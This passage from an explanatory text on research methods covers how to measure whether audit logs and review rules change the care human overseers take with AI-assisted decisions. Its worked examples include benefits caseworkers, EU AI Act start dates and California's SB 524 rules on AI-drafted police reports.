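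| | Before | After, same number of mistakes | After, 40% fewer mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Share of those claimants who appeal | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of their appeals that succeed | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Appeals upheld | 20 | 45 | 27 |

In the last column, the caseworkers have improved a good deal, but the tribunal upholds more appeals than before. A record that claimants can obtain may well make caseworkers more careful, much as invoices discouraged Chilean firms from hiding sales, but you couldn't tell that from the appeal figures alone.

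Independent experts can avoid this problem by deciding a random sample of claims again. They can include claims from before the new log was introduced, which gives the researcher a baseline even if nobody planned the study in advance. The experts should see only the kinds of document that exist for both periods, because fuller files would help them find more mistakes in the later claims.

### Offices that get the log at different times

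A national agency might install a log in some offices a year before the rest. A *difference-in-differences* study compares how much the two groups of offices change. Suppose upheld appeals per 1,000 decisions fall from 12 to 8 in the offices with the log, and from 11 to 10 in those still waiting for it. The estimated effect is

(8 − 12) − (10 − 11) = −3

or three fewer upheld appeals per 1,000 decisions. Subtracting the second group's change removes anything that affected all the offices equally, such as a stricter tribunal. It also removes constant differences between them, so it doesn't matter if the early offices always made fewer mistakes.

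The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the log both groups would have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if the early offices were already improving faster, which is possible because managers who volunteer for a new log may be the ones who were already tightening their procedures. If their offices would have reached 9 upheld appeals per 1,000 decisions without the log, it prevented one per 1,000, not three. The researcher can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but can't prove that they would have continued to without the log.

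The estimated effect can depend even on whether changes are measured in numbers or percentages. Suppose upheld appeals fall from 12 to 9 in offices with the log and from 4 to 3 in offices without it. Both groups fell by a quarter, so the estimated effect is zero if we assume that, without the log, both would have changed by the same percentage. If we assume they would have changed by the same number of appeals, the estimated effect is −2. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) advises researchers to justify parallel trends for the form of the outcome they use.

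When offices adopt the log in several waves, a careless analysis may compare offices that have just got it with offices that already have it. If the log's effect in the first wave is still growing, this comparison understates its effect in the second. For example, if upheld appeals fall by three in the second wave and by another two in the first, the log appears to have prevented only one. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) calls such comparisons "forbidden" and warns that wrong information about who adopted when makes them more likely. For instance, an office might count as unlogged even though its manager has kept a spreadsheet of overrides for years.

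An agency that can't install the log everywhere at once could draw lots for the order, which would make the rollout a randomised trial with little extra work. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that the standard difference-in-differences calculation then gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average effect.

#### Early reactions and bundled changes

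People may react before the log starts. Suppose the agency announces in October that the log will start in January, and caseworkers in the first offices become more careful straight away. Upheld appeals fall from 12 to 10 by December. A researcher who uses December as the baseline then estimates the effect as (8 − 10) − (10 − 11) = −1 instead of −3. The December baseline could also overstate the effect, for example if caseworkers rush doubtful cases through before recording begins.

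The obvious remedy is to use a baseline from before the announcement. *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (2025) lists limited anticipation among the assumptions that such methods share, meaning that people may react early, but only within a known period. If the researcher isn't sure how long that period was, *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) gives a way to test how much the result depends on the assumptions of limited anticipation and parallel trends.

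New logs also tend to be introduced alongside other changes, such as staff training or a new version of the AI. If upheld appeals fall by 5 per 1,000 decisions in offices that get both a new model and a new log, the log may have contributed nothing. To find out, the researcher needs to compare these offices with others that got the new model but kept the old log. If upheld appeals fall by 4 per 1,000 there, the log accounts for at most a small part of the improvement. If every office got both on the same day, the researcher can't separate their effects.

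### A threshold for review

Some organisations review every decision above a set threshold. Suppose a supervisor checks all claims where the AI's fraud score is 0.80 or higher. Claims that score 0.79 and 0.81 should be very similar, except that a supervisor will read the decision on the claim that scored 0.81. A *regression discontinuity* study fits a line to the caseworkers' error rates on each side of the threshold and measures the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

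*Designing Discontinuities* (2023) names two conditions for this to work. People must not be able to control precisely which side of the threshold a case falls on, and nothing else about the cases may change abruptly at that point. A threshold based on the AI's score is fairly safe because a caseworker can't change the score. One based on payment amount is less safe because a caseworker who wants to avoid review could split one payment of €5,200 into two. *Placebo Discontinuity Design* (2025) gives a similar example, in which school administrators who know the enrolment threshold for opening another class may inflate their enrolment figures to reach it.

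The McCrary test checks whether the number of cases jumps at the threshold, which would suggest this kind of manipulation. If there are normally about 100 claims in each €100 band, but 160 just below €5,000 and 40 just above it, somebody is probably moving them. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) also recommends looking for gaps at false thresholds, such as 0.70, where no rule changes. A gap there suggests the method is picking up something other than the rule's effect. Neither check would reveal that the software turns the score red at 0.80, which could change decisions whether or not a supervisor reads those decisions.

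For an audit trail, caseworkers also have to know the threshold before they decide, or review can't affect their decision. The researcher has to judge the caseworker's original choice, because the supervisor may have corrected it afterwards. Upheld appeals would be a misleading measure here, since they depend on the corrected decision.

Even a clean gap in error rates across the review threshold can exaggerate the benefit of review. Suppose caseworkers would get 12% of claims near the threshold wrong if nobody reviewed any. With the rule, they get 10% wrong just above it and 14% just below, because they shift time from claims that nobody will check to those that someone will. The gap is 4 points, but if there are equally many claims on each side, the total number of mistakes hasn't changed. The office logs claims on both sides, so the study measures the effect of review rather than the effect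 of logging.

### Random checks that already happen

An organisation that already checks a random sample of its decisions can estimate the error rate for all of them, including those that nobody appealed, if the checks are thorough. It can then compare this rate before and after it changes its log, provided that the checkers keep the same standard and don't rely on the log to find mistakes.

Random checks also let a researcher study what happens after a review. In the benefits office, 40 caseworkers each handle 50 flags a week, and supervisors read a random 1% of the entries. Each caseworker has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of having at least one entry read in a given week, so about 16 of the 40 will. If those 16 hear about their reviews on Friday, the researcher can compare their decisions the following week with those of the other 24, because chance decided who was in which group.

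This works only if the selection was random. Supervisors might replace a tedious file with an easier one, or skip reviews when they are busy, so the researcher should group people by whether the software selected them, not by whether a supervisor reviewed them. Caseworkers who handle more flags are also more likely to be selected (the chance is 63% for someone who handles 100), so the comparison should be between people with similar workloads.

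The comparison shows the effect of a recent review, but not the effect of the general chance of being reviewed, because all 40 caseworkers face that chance. To measure the second effect, the researcher would have to find offices that review at different rates, or one that changed its rate, and use difference-in-differences again.

### Two changes in the law

New laws on AI records give researchers some opportunities to use these methods, though none of them is ideal.

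| | EU, Annex III uses | EU, Annex I products | California, SB 524 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Benefits decisions | Medical devices | Police reports drafted by AI |
| Start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 1 January 2026 |
| Who holds the record | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers | Police departments |
| Outcome outside the record | Appeals upheld by tribunals | Diagnoses confirmed by later tests | Accuracy of reports against video |
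| Main difficulty | Many duties start together | Different sectors from Annex III | No duty to keep drafts or disclose AI use before 2026 |

#### The EU's start dates

For eight months from December 2027, the EU's logging and oversight duties will apply to Annex III uses but not to Annex I products. Annex III covers areas such as essential services, employment and law enforcement, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Comparing the two groups during this staggered introduction probably won't isolate the effect of the duties, because there is little reason to expect mistakes in benefits offices and in hospitals to follow parallel trends.

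Comparing similar offices would be better, since systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. But a significant design change usually means a new version of the AI, so the duties and the new version would start at the same time. A researcher also cannot rely on the date when an office bought its system, because the exemption covers a type and model of system, according to the preamble to the European Union's regulation. An office that buys a system in 2028 may therefore be exempt if somebody else lawfully used the same model in 2027.

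Public authorities have until August 2030 to make exempt systems comply, and they will probably do so at different times. The best comparison could be between authorities that comply early and those that comply late, if the researcher can account for the early ones having chosen their timing.

Whatever the comparison, the duty to keep logs comes with other duties. In the European Commission's text, Article 26 also requires deployers to use trained overseers, to tell workers before using such a system at their workplace, and to tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them. Any of these could change decisions, and the last could also change how many people appeal. A simple before-and-after comparison would measure the combined effect of all these duties.

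Researchers who want to use these dates need to collect baseline data before them. The tribunal will have its own appeal figures, but in many cases the office can delete its logs after six months, so someone has to arrange to keep them. Some offices may have little to keep. The IAPP article on evidence gaps, written when the duties were still due in August 2026, says small deployers would lack proof of log retention. Other offices may have installed logs early to meet that original date, so their behaviour could have changed long before the new date.

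#### Police reports in California

California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The law covers software that drafts police reports from camera footage or an officer's dictation. The officer is the overseer here, and changing the AI's draft is a kind of override.

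Under the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces in an unofficial copy, police departments must have these rules for reports written wholly or partly with AI:

- The report names the AI program and states that AI helped to write it.
- The officer signs to confirm having reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- The department keeps the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
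- For the same period, it keeps an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio the report is based on.

A California Senate press release claims that the law makes reports more accurate as well as more transparent. Researchers can use the kept drafts to test part of this claim. They can compare the first draft with the signed report to see what the officer changed, and compare both with the footage to see whether the changes corrected mistakes. The law requires the trail to identify the footage but doesn't itself say how long the department must keep it, so researchers should check early how long it will be available.

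The law as enacted does not require the trail to record who edited the report, although Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing* says it does. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments narrowed the audit trail rules before the bill passed, which may explain the difference.

The harder problem is finding a baseline, because the law didn't require departments to keep drafts before 2026. A count of officers' corrections could rise from nothing to thousands just because the drafts are now kept, which is an extreme form of the capture problem in the override example. Final reports exist for both periods, though, and independent raters could compare them with footage without relying on the audit trail. In a study by the criminologist Ian Adams, AI-generated reports got significantly worse ratings for accuracy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego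 looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026). The researcher would still have to find out which of the older reports AI had helped to write.

All California departments came under the law on the same day, so none can serve as an unaffected comparison. Departments in other states might serve as one if they use the same software and have no similar rule. Researchers could also compare AI-assisted reports with reports that officers in the same department wrote themselves. This comparison fails if the law changes which reports officers give to the AI, for example if they stop using it for serious crimes because a defence lawyer might ask for the draft.

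Departments can also respond by not using AI. In December 2025, San Diego's police department told officers that it had approved no AI tools for writing reports. The Los Angeles Times reports that by 31 July 2026 the department was asking vendors about one. The department would therefore have no approved AI reports from the months around the law's start. Neighbouring Chula Vista already uses AI to write reports, and Los Angeles has agreed a $235 million deal that includes a tool to draft summaries from body camera audio.

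These choices can distort statewide averages. Suppose two departments each produce 1,000 AI-assisted reports a year. Serious mistakes appear in 5% of the first department's reports and 15% of the second's, so the average is 10%. If the first department stops using AI because of the law, the average for AI-assisted reports rises to 15%, although no officer has become less careful. The researcher should therefore follow the same departments over time.

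Court outcomes are a poor substitute for comparing reports with footage. Prosecutors and courts hold data on dropped charges and excluded evidence, but defence lawyers can use the new disclosure to see which reports to challenge. As with benefits appeals, successful challenges could increase even if the reports improve.

### What interviews and observation add

Figures can show that nothing changed after a log was introduced, but not whether overseers knew about the log. Researchers can find that out through interviews, especially if they check the answers against what really happens.

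| Question for the overseer | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|
| What does the system record about your decisions? | The fields in a recent decision record |
| Who reads those records, and how often? | The software's own list of who opened which entries |
| What happened the last time someone found a mistake? | Notes from reviews, complaints and appeals |

Mistaken answers can be as useful as correct ones. In the small model, caseworkers start checking when supervisors read about 6% of the entries. If supervisors read 1% but caseworkers believe it is 10%, the log may prompt checking for now but stop doing so once they learn the truth. If supervisors read 10% but caseworkers believe nobody does, the office could get more checking just by telling staff about the reviews. In California, officers will notice the statement about AI on their reports, but may not know that the department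 keeps the first draft or that outsiders might ask to see it.

Interviews with managers help with the other threats. Managers can say why an office adopted the log early, when staff first heard of it and what else changed that month. These facts rarely appear in a dataset, and a difference-in-differences study can be badly wrong without them.

People are less reliable about how they made a particular decision, and may misremember it, as the pilots in the cockpit simulation did. Watching them work is better for this. An observer may see two caseworkers settle a doubtful flag in the corridor, or see someone choose the first reason on the menu every time. But people often behave better when someone is watching, so observation is a poor way to measure how often these things happen.

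As in a trial, the researcher should hold most interviews after collecting the main outcome data, so that the interviews don't draw attention to the log. If some have to happen earlier, the researcher can hold them in a few offices and leave those offices out of the comparison.
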